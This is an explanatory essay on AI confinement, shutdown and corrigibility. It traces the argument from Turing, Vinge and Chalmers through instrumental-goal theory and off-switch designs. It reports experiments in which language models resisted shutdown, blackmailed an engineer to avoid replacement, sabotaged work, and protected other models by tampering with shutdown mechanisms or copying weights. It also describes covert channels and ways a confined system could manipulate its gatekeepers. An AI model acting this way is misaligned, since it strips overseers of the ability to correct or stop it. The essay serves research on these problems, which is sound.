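# Why a superintelligence could escape confinement or become indispensable, and so be hard to shut down or reset

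## What confinement, shutdown and reset mean, and where the argument came from

A common first response to the dangers of very capable AI is to propose running the system on a computer with no outside connections, watching what it does, and cutting the power if it misbehaves. This plan is appealing because every computer needs power, and nobody has to settle what the system wants, or whether it wants anything.

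Critics of the proposal give two answers. The system may get out first, most likely by influencing its guards, since it can talk to them and they can let it out. Or it may stay where its operators put it and become so useful that people refuse to unplug it or depend on it too much to do so. Both answers are decades older than today's AI systems, and the second goes back to Victorian fiction.

### The terms

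A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including planning and persuasion. Those two skills matter here because a system that excelled at chemistry but couldn't deal with people would be much easier to confine.

*Confinement*, also called boxing or containment, means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators allow. A channel might be a text window, a folder of output files or a connection to one laboratory instrument. AI companies now use a software form of confinement called a *sandbox*, usually an isolated computing environment for tests or training. An *oracle* is a confined system that is only allowed to answer questions. A *gatekeeper* is a person who deals with a confined system and can release it or widen its access. An engineer who can approve a network connection is a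 gatekeeper, even if they don't think of themselves as a guard.

*Shutdown* means stopping every running copy of a system. An AI model consists of *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Switching off one machine may therefore leave the same model running on many others. A *kill switch* is a technical or legal mechanism for forcing a shutdown in an emergency. A *reset*, which is milder than a shutdown, returns the system to an earlier state. The system loses whatever it has learned or planned since then, but it can go back to work. *Dependence* means that removing a system would harm its users so much that they hesitate or refuse to remove it.

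Locks and switches belong to a wider family. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), divided the ways of keeping an advanced AI system safe into two. *Capability control* limits what the system is able to do. *Motivation control* (Bostrom wrote "motivation selection", and most researchers would now say alignment) shapes its goals so that it does not want to do harm. IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, carried a summary of the book that lists four kinds of capability control:

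- Boxing restricts the system's channels to the world.
- Incentive design arranges its surroundings so that cooperation pays.
- Stunting keeps the system slow, small or ill-informed.
- Tripwiring adds automatic checks that stop the system when it shows signs of something dangerous.

The everyday proposal relies only on capability control. It would obstruct a system that tried to leave, but it does nothing to keep the system from wanting to leave. Bostrom also insisted that developers must put either kind of control in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may have such an advantage over people that they can no longer constrain it.

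### The idea that a confined mind would get out

Alan Turing brought up the off switch on BBC radio in May 1951. He said that if machines came to think better than people, humanity as a species would "feel greatly humbled", even if people kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He placed this danger to human pride within the next thousand years and did not discuss whether the switch would work. In a second talk that year, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage. Scholars still disagree about how much he was joking.

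In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

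Confinement entered the discussion as an alternative to relying on a machine's docility. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler argued that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their output, and use it safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", and gave a thought experiment that writers have repeated ever since.

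Vinge asks you to imagine being locked in your house, with only a narrow data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He argues that, given some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

The prisoner's advantage is time to think between messages. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, a year in the house takes about half a minute outside. A prisoner could spend ten years composing one piece of advice and deliver it about five minutes after starting, and the masters would then have to judge it at ordinary speed. Narrowing the data link does little to reduce this advantage. The prisoner also doesn't break anything. The masters asked for advice, and they act on it because it is good.

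The prisoner in this story is also no cleverer than the reader, only faster, which makes it an easier opponent for the guards than a more intelligent mind would be. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and guessed that one would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at his ratio is still tens of thousands of years of thought. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. To illustrate it, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and suggested that a thousand years of doggy living might never add up to one human insight.

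Vinge had a different objection to Drexler's other barrier, rules built into the machine's mind. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous model. Even if the rules worked, owners might have a strong commercial or military reason to leave them out.

Seventeen years later, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) worked out the escape argument step by step in *The Singularity*. (Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which minds greater than human drive events and older forecasts become useless.) Chalmers separated internal constraints, on how an AI system is built, from external ones, on its relations with people. Bostrom later drew a similar distinction, but he put deliberately limiting a mind, which he called stunting, under capability control, while Chalmers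 counted it as an internal constraint.

Chalmers considered an ideal form of external constraint, which he called a "leakproof" singularity. Developers would create AI systems inside a simulated world whose laws kept any action there from reaching the outside world. The systems could build smarter successors over any number of generations, while people watched and decided whether any were safe to release.

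Chalmers then criticized this ideal. A system that had no effect on people would be useless to them, so they must at least observe it, and observing it already lets information out. The observers will also have some way to give the system more access if they choose, for example to the internet or a robot body. If the system can talk to them, it can say it would use that access to cure diseases, end poverty and save people who will otherwise die in the coming months. Chalmers cited the AI-box experiments, role-playing games in which one person plays the confined machine and tries to talk another into releasing it. Forbidding conversation is not enough, because a system that has read human texts can model human psychology and behave in whatever way makes the observers want to let it out.

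So the designers must stop information from leaking in as well as out. They should tell the system nothing about people and leave no hint that anyone designed its world. But a far superior mind might find traces of design that they had missed. Even without such traces, it could act on the possibility that designers exist. Chalmers concluded that a leakproof singularity is an unattainable ideal, and wrote of a superintelligence in a virtual world that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will."

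Chalmers still saw value in confinement, and thought it more likely to work in the early stages, when systems would be only somewhat beyond human level. He recommended studying the first such systems in virtual worlds, which he considered almost certainly safer than giving them bodies, and then relaxing the barriers in stages. He also gave an early example of a reason to leave a system on even if the off switch works. If the systems inside a simulation were conscious, switching it off would amount to genocide, so that might be out of the question, though people could still slow the simulation's clock.

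In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the most restrictive form of confinement, an oracle that does nothing except answer questions. They chose it because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved considerably harder than expected, and an oracle looked like a smaller problem. They discussed various methods of controlling one, including the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal to reset it after each answer. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous.

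Bostrom's book brought the argument to a general audience two years later and treated capability control as a supplement to getting the system's goals right. In *Superintelligence 13*, the host of an online reading group on the book compared capability control to slowing down AI research. It buys time, but a careful developer's restrained system falls behind as soon as someone less careful builds an unrestrained one. Vinge had made the same point about competition. The host acknowledged that this might be too gloomy, because a restrained system might turn out to be nearly as useful as an unrestrained one, or useful enough to help people reach a more stable position.

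### The idea that people could not bring themselves to switch it off

In 1951, Turing predicted that machines would take control in the way Samuel Butler had described in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The novel's narrator comes upon a country that has destroyed most of its machines, and reads the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it. Much of the treatise argues that machines improve far faster than animals do, so people should not assume that humans will remain dominant. It also argues that people already depend on machines to live, and would be extinct within weeks if they lost every tool and the knowledge to make new ones. According to the treatise, people welcome each improvement because it is useful, and machines gain control by steps too small to notice. The Erewhonians destroy their machines while they still can, and fight a civil war over it.

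E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) follows a society that let itself become dependent on a machine. People live underground, each alone in a cell, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. No one alive understands the whole of it. When it begins to fail, people complain, then get used to the faults, and some pray to it. The Machine has no plan and no ill will toward them, but when it stops, they die because they have lost the ability to live without it.

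The version of the argument that technologists know best comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. Writing as FC (1995), he set it out in a few paragraphs of *Industrial Society and Its Future*, a long attack on industrial civilisation. *The Washington Post* printed the manifesto after he threatened to send another bomb if no newspaper did. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the paragraphs containing the argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, naming their author only on the next page. Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted them again in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*. Kaczynski had maimed a friend of Joy's, and Joy called the bombings murderous and "criminally insane", but he reluctantly admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

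Kaczynski starts by supposing that machines can do everything better than people can. In his scenario, people let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. He does not claim that anyone would hand power to the machines, or that they would seize it. As society grows more complicated, the decisions needed to keep it running eventually become too complex for any human being to make intelligently, and the machines are then in effective control. People could still turn the machines off, but they would be so dependent on them that "turning them off would amount to suicide."

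The passage also describes a second case, in which people keep control of the machines. A tiny elite can shut them down and no longer needs anyone else's labour. This fear is about who controls the machines, rather than whether people depend on them too heavily to shut them down.

Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, and was surprised when Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with robots and seems to have meant this as reassurance. It is less reassuring about dependence on machines, because in Butler's and Kaczynski's accounts, people become unable to go back by getting used to each change.

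The second route, becoming indispensable, requires neither a hostile machine nor an escape. For example, an oracle might stay in its sealed computer, deceive no one and give electricity companies excellent advice on balancing their grids. After fifteen years, the engineers who did that work by hand might have retired, and the grids might have changed so much that only the oracle's methods could keep them stable. If someone then found a fault in the oracle, they could still switch it off, but doing so would black out the country. Better confinement would not have prevented this. Good motives in the machine would not have prevented the dependence either, and might have sped it up, because people rely most on what they trust.

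## Why a capable system might resist being switched off

Vinge's prisoner wants to leave the house, as any reader would, but a machine might not. People evolved to fear death, and engineers don't have to program that fear into a machine. The escape argument therefore needs some other reason for a machine to resist confinement or shutdown. The usual one assumes only that the machine has a task and enough foresight to work out that it can't complete the task if it is switched off.

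### The argument from instrumental goals

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, uses a harmless-sounding example, a robot that plays chess. If the robot rates its options by how much good chess they lead to, it will rate being turned off very low, because it can't play chess while it is off, and it will try to prevent this if it can. Omohundro expected the same reasoning to lead the robot to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, put the argument more briefly: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that a nine-year-old nephew followed the argument easily, while people at the lectures had stood up red in the face and screamed.

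Bostrom (2012) generalized the claim in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that some objectives help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will probably pursue them. These objectives are called *instrumental goals*, and the standard example is staying in operation. An agent that doesn't value its own survival still has a reason to keep operating if its goal lies partly in the future and its actions could help achieve it. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word for such tendencies, "drives", because it suggests an urge. For example, people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file them.

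A system that values only finishing its task can have a reason to disable its off switch, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that the system will finish its task 90% of the time if it stays on, that there is a 20% chance of someone switching it off first, and that disabling the switch lowers its score by 0.05, where a finished task scores 1. If it leaves the switch alone, it can succeed only in the 80% of cases where nobody presses it, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. The system will therefore disable the switch, and it would do so for any chance of a press above about 5.6%.

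The same reasoning applies to a reset, perhaps more strongly. Bostrom pointed out that software can run as many copies, so stopping one copy may do little harm to a program's goals if others with the same goals keep running. A reset that restores a version from before the system had its present goals is worse for those goals, because the restored system will pursue different ones.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun is the best-known critic of this argument. He thinks the will to survive is a product of evolution, and that machines will lack it unless somebody builds it in. This doesn't answer Omohundro, because the sum above doesn't include a will to survive. It is a stronger objection to an assumption behind the sum, that the machine pursues only one goal. If the system also counted defying its operators as a loss of 0.2, disabling the switch would be worth only 0.65, so the system would leave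 it alone.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the same point in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Survival may help an agent achieve one goal without helping with everything it values, which may include people's wishes and wellbeing. Thorstad is criticizing the use of the argument to predict existential catastrophe. To support that prediction, its defenders must show that systems would resist shutdown even when continuing would be catastrophic, and a catastrophe would also ruin many goals. The argument doesn't have to meet that high standard in ordinary cases. Operators will also want to stop a system over a modest fault or a suspicion they can't yet prove, and the system then has much less reason not to finish its work.

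In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis by supposing that an agent gets its desires at random and asking which choices decision theory would then favour. The resulting biases include one toward choices that leave less to chance and one toward keeping its present desires. The second bias supports Bostrom's claim that a system would resist being reset more than it supports Omohundro's claim that it would resist being switched off.

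### A system that is unsure what people want

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague (2016) looked for a machine that would have its own reason to keep its off switch working. They described a game between a human and a robot that has an action in mind. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. The human can't write all of it down but may recognize a bad plan.

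Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits, a well-informed human will allow the good action and veto the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain of 4 is the expected harm that the veto prevents. Because the robot is trying to serve the human, a press of the switch is evidence that its plan was wrong. A power cut caused by lightning would not be evidence about the plan, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, the robot never loses by waiting, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human.

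The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain and when the human makes mistakes. The table uses the same payoffs of +10 and −10. In the last column, the human is as likely to misjudge a good action as a bad one.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Gain from waiting | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
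| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

With these payoffs, the robot does better by waiting only while the human errs less often than the robot would. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence this way, since it would by definition out-think people at nearly everything. People might still know their own wishes better than it does, but perhaps not forever. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's job is clear, the toddler's judgement is poor, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. A system far more capable than its operators might have similar grounds for not letting them switch it off.

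The system must also be uncertain about the goal itself, not just about how to achieve it. A year earlier, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) described programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and plan to complain if it does anything alarming. The system is unsure what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that it should maximise their satisfaction.

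Thorstad relies on a similar idea in replying to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved from six assumptions that an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference. Thorstad answers with the example of a dog that has picked up something foul on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. In the same way, a request to shut down could change what an agent prefers, both because the request is a sign of danger and because the agent may care about doing as people ask. The first reason has the same weakness as the off-switch game, because a request is a sign of danger only if the person making it might know something the system does not.

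### Making a system indifferent to the switch, or eager for it

Soares and colleagues called a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with its makers' attempts to correct it, including by turning it off. Such a system would have no incentive to resist. The researchers did not want to rely on obstacles to stop a system from resisting, and thought it unwise to build one that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

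The obvious way to make a system accept shutdown is to give it credit for shutting down when told, but it is hard to set the right amount. In the earlier calculation, leaving the switch alone was worth 0.72 and disabling it 0.85. A credit of 0.5 for an obedient shutdown raises the first figure to 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so the system still disables the switch. A credit of 0.9, which matches what it could expect from carrying on, raises the figure to 0.9, and the system leaves the switch alone. A credit of 2 makes shutdown the best outcome for the system, so it will try to get somebody to press the switch. Soares and colleagues proved that credits can fail by being too small or too large, and noted that, when the credit is too large, a system that cannot reach its own switch might deliberately do harm so that its alarmed programmers press it.

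If the system also loses 0.05 by provoking a press, any credit between 0.65 and about 0.96 is safe. That range exists only because the system loses something by tampering. As the loss falls toward zero, the range narrows to exactly 0.9, so a more capable system, which loses less by tampering, needs a more exact credit.

A system becomes indifferent to shutdown if, when it is shut down, it is credited with the value it would have expected from carrying on. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) worked out a version of this for systems that learn by trial and error. Their example of the problem is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for bringing in boxes from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it in, so outdoor work brings an average reward of only about 0.5. The robot learns to stay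 indoors, although its owners want the boxes brought in. If it could reach the shutdown button, it might learn to disable the button instead.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour, separate from the task it is learning. The robot then learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some standard learning methods already work this way, and others need only a small change. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that the approach works for an idealised learner with unlimited computing power, and they offered this result as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligence must resist shutdown.

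An indifferent system has no reason to resist shutdown, but the known flaw is that it also has no reason to keep the switch working. If the cable to the button frays, the system gains nothing by mending it or telling anyone, although Soares and colleagues had listed doing so among the things a corrigible system should do. It also doesn't prepare for a shutdown. A system that runs a chemical plant on the assumption that nobody will stop it may start a reaction that only it can safely finish. The reference article *Utility indifference* describes one formula for the credit that researchers now consider flawed, because it subtracts the value of the shutdown goal and so risks giving the system a reason to damage that goal.

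Thornley proposes that an agent should compare only futures of the same length, so that it never prefers a longer life to a shorter one. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way in a game where they collect coins on a grid, and the agents came close to the intended behaviour. Thorstad objects that this method can make agents less useful. In one such game, pressing a button extends play from two moves to five, which lets the agent reach more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but an agent trained by this method picks between the short and long games at random, however many coins the long one holds. Much useful work takes time, and an agent with no preference for finishing it will often do less of it.

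Other researchers have embraced the second failure and made shutdown the system's goal. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue that if such a system became able to escape human control, it would use that ability to reach its off button and shut itself down. They consider the objection from Soares and colleagues that the system might manipulate people into pressing the button, and judge it less serious than it looks. The objection is still hard to dismiss, because to get any work out of the system, its owners must keep the button out of its reach and offer to press it as a reward. The system might then get the button pressed more effectively by threatening people than by working.

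All of these designs assume that somebody can specify what the system values. Developers of today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't write down a table of values. The models pick up their dispositions from human writing and later training, so researchers have to run tests to find out how they respond to a shutdown.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported the best-known test of whether models resist shutdown in 2025. Thorstad describes a later version with thirteen leading models. Each model received a series of maths problems and had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's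 o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

Those models had been told to finish the problems and had not been told to allow a shutdown, so the high rates may show little more than that they followed instructions. When Palisade added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt added that it should comply even if this stopped it from finishing, and 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Results varied with the prompt, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the highest rate Palisade recorded under explicit instructions not to interfere was 97%.

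Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, thought the instructions were to blame. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team rebuilt the test and ran it a thousand times in each condition on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade did, counting even a brief look around the computer before complying as a failure.

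- With no advance warning, Gemini complied 7% of the time.
- With a warning that a shutdown might come and an order to allow it, Gemini complied 84% of the time.
- With a clear statement that shutdown took precedence over the maths, and directions for how to comply, it did so every time. It also complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it and that its own copy would be wiped.
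- When the shutdown came after the maths was finished, it complied every time, even without the clearer instructions.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite a warning, the team found that its written reasoning included the suspicion that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. They concluded that the test was too unclear to show whether the models wanted to survive, and that it pointed to a risk of accidents from unclear instructions.

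In the comments below the write-up, one reader replied that this missed the interesting part. A model that has a task, recognizes that shutdown would prevent it and acts to stop the shutdown is doing what Omohundro described, and its yielding to a clear order shows only that it currently gives orders higher priority. One of the investigators answered that protecting a current task because of a recent instruction differs from a general tendency toward self-preservation, for which the results gave no evidence. Both points seem right. The instrumental argument never required a general tendency toward self-preservation, and the model's habit of obeying clear instructions substitutes, for now, for a corrigible design. An operator who relies on that habit has to foresee each conflict and write instructions for it in advance.

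Later tests have tried to avoid the ambiguity. *Existential Indifference* describes a 2026 benchmark in which a model must decide whether new software should replace old software, once as the old system and once as its possible replacement. If the model invents switching costs in the first role and dismisses the same costs in the second, the researchers infer a bias toward keeping itself. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade moved its own test to a physical robot in December 2025 and again saw some resistance. The paper also notes that resistance differs markedly between companies' models, which suggests that it depends on training choices and is not inherent in the technology.

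None of these tests can establish a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tries to shift a small model's answers toward accepting shutdown, warns that a preference for staying on in a test does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective. For someone trying to shut a system down, the behaviour matters more than the motive, but anyone trying to train the behaviour away needs to know what causes it.

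### The blackmail experiment and what training changed

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let Claude Opus 4 read the emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that an engineer who was having an affair was about to replace the model with a new system. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, notes that Anthropic later tested sixteen models and found the same problem in those of other companies. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates between 65% and 96% for leading models from the major companies.

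The models' written reasoning has the form of the instrumental argument. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model instructed to serve American interests writes that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", and then turns to the affair. But Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, doubt that the model worked this out for itself. They think that Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, which left it unprepared for situations where it acts on its own. In their view, it treated the emails as the opening of a drama and did what AI systems in stories tend to do. As evidence, they found that Claude behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

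They then tried to train the behaviour out, mostly in older Claude models. They measured the results on three tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first used about ten thousand examples, closely resembling the tests, in which an AI resists the temptation. This cut the average rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. They got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the AI faces no temptation and instead advises a person who has an ethical dilemma. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

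Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these methods, scored zero on the tests, but a good score may only mean that a model has learned the test. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out situations in which even Opus 4.5 would take harmful action on its own.

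In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the progress on blackmail but report other failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, models ran an experiment that they had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did so. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use. But the results show that models can act against their operators over something other than their own survival.

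Research at the University of California in 2026 examined *peer preservation*, in which a model acts to keep a different model from being shut down. This behavior is harder to explain with the instrumental argument, since Omohundro's chess robot would protect another machine only if that helped it play chess. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists methods that include inflating test scores, tampering with shutdown mechanisms and copying the other model's weights, and notes that models often did this without any explicit incentive. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models may be imitating a human instinct to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, some resistance to shutdown comes from what models have learned from people, and could appear even in a system with no task of its own to protect.

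## Why a confined system that gives useful answers can still affect the world

A system might resist its operators because of its task or because of habits it picked up from human writing, but it could do no harm if nothing it did ever reached the outside world. Its builders could easily arrange that. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. The system would then be safe but useless, because people want a superintelligence for things like new medicines and better power grids. To get these, people have to receive the system's answers and then do something they would not otherwise have done.

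A confined system's answers are useful only if they change someone's decision, and changing a decision affects the world. Operators can limit that influence, but removing it entirely would also remove the benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI companies now heavily favour usefulness over confinement, connecting their models to the internet and to people's email because models with more access make more money.

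### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a narrower version of the problem in the early 1970s, when programs belonging to different people often shared one large machine. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The customer wants the result but doesn't want the program to send its owner the data. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

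Lampson listed ways the data could get out. The program might save it in a file that the owner can open later, or send the owner a message. It might encode the data in the bill, since the owner gets a copy, and even a bill with a strict format could carry a few bits or tens of bits. The program could also alternate between calculating and reading from the disk, so that another program running at the same time could pick up the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. This signal would be faint and noisy, but he noted that a suitable code could get a message through reliably as long as the effect on the machine wasn't zero.

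Lampson called such a route, which nobody built for communication, a *covert channel*. Total isolation would close all of these channels, but he judged it impractical because the program couldn't use even the machine's ordinary services. He thought a trusted supervising program could block every channel on a list, but he doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system. A customer willing to accept some leakage could save money by limiting its rate instead.

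Confining a superintelligence is harder than the problem Lampson described. He worried only about information that reached somebody other than the customer, so he didn't count the answer the customer had asked for as a leak. But a superintelligence can influence the world through that answer. Lampson did mention that a program might harm its customer by failing to do what its owner advertised. He saw no general technical remedy except certifying the program, but noted that the customer would at least have the wrong output as evidence, which is little help if the customer can't tell that the output is wrong.

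### Isolation, simulated worlds and short answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed the main barriers in their 2012 paper on oracles. The most familiar is physical isolation, in which the operators put the computer in a sealed room, disconnect it from every network and leave it a single text terminal. This stops files and messages, but covert channels are harder to stop because a running computer also gives off heat, noise and radio waves. Isolation also leaves the terminal in place so that people can read the answers and act on them.

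Operators could also test the system in a simulated world like the one Chalmers considered. Besides dealing with the leaks he described, they would have to decide how realistic to make it. A crude simulation won't produce answers about real medicine or power grids, and the system may recognize it as a test and behave well until the test is over. But a simulation realistic enough to be useful would teach the system much of what it needs to know about the people outside.

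A narrow output channel limits how much information can come through the terminal. If the oracle can only reply "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.585, so 1,000 answers carry at most about 1,585 bits. At eight bits per character, that is roughly 200 characters of text, or two or three lines of print. A code that exploited the regularities of English might fit a thousand characters into the same number of bits. A fifty-page design document with 3,000 characters per page contains 1.2 million bits, about 750 times as many as the 1,000 answers.

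Limiting a system to a thousand short answers prevents it from producing a large program or a long, carefully composed plea for release. It also rules out a design document, which may be what people wanted from the system. Every extra bit of output that operators allow for useful content can also carry harmful content.

### Why counting bits is not enough

The number of bits measures how much the oracle can tell people, but even a single bit may have large consequences. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item from a list of 1,048,576. If chemists already have a list of a million compounds, along with the recipes and equipment to make any of them, the oracle can determine which one they make with twenty bits, without transmitting the recipe.

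Users can also defeat the limit themselves. Someone who wants a long document can ask whether its first bit is a 1, then ask about the second bit, and so on to the end. Software that sent a hundred questions a second would retrieve all 1.2 million bits of the design document in under three and a half hours.

Even a true answer can steer events. An oracle can sway a decision about a policy without lying, by listing five real risks and omitting the sixth. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explains that a forecast can also make itself come true, because once somebody reads it and acts on it, it is one of the causes of what it describes. If several forecasts would each come true once people heard them, a system rewarded for accuracy can choose the one whose outcome it prefers.

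Suppose an oracle publicly forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 99% chance of failure, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank does fail 99% of the time. If it announces a 10% chance, most depositors stay, and the bank fails 10% of the time. Both forecasts give the correct probability, but the 99% forecast has a lower average squared error (0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01) than the 10% forecast (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). An oracle that chose its forecasts only to minimize this error would announce 99% and ruin the bank, because that makes the outcome easier to predict.

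A system could come to behave like this without anyone training it to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or that competition between developers might favour models that make self-fulfilling forecasts. One remedy is to ask what will happen given a particular reaction to the forecast. A forecast affects events through people's reactions, so fixing the reaction removes its influence. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes that the oracle should give a set of values that treats all the self-fulfilling ones even-handedly, so that it has no choice to exploit. Neither remedy helps much when people want a plan or an invention instead of a forecast.

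### Checking what nobody could have invented

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a confined system that may talk to only one person, Alice. To build something that no human could have designed, she must carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand. They argue that the system now has arms and legs, in effect: "It's just that we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" This argument doesn't require the system to talk her into anything against her wishes, because building what it designs is her job.

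One reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can check the solution to a sudoku that took hours to solve, and engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand even if they would never have thought of the design. This reply works when people can state exactly what they want and test for it. But testing that a machine does its job doesn't show that it does nothing else, and a test can end before some effects appear, as when a three-year drug trial misses a harm that begins in the tenth year.

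This is more worrying if the system is trying to deceive its users. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to inspecting a machine from an advanced alien civilisation that has a powerful incentive to trick the inspectors. If the system is merely fallible, it won't deliberately hide its mistakes, and ordinary testing will find many of them. A hostile system could choose flaws that the tests miss.

Research on language models offers a small example of output that carries information people can't detect by reading it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the numbers contained no reference to animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a training shortcut that adjusts a small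 set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The first model wasn't deliberately hiding anything, but a gatekeeper who approved its numbers after reading them would have missed how they could affect another AI system.

### Two oracles with less reason to manipulate

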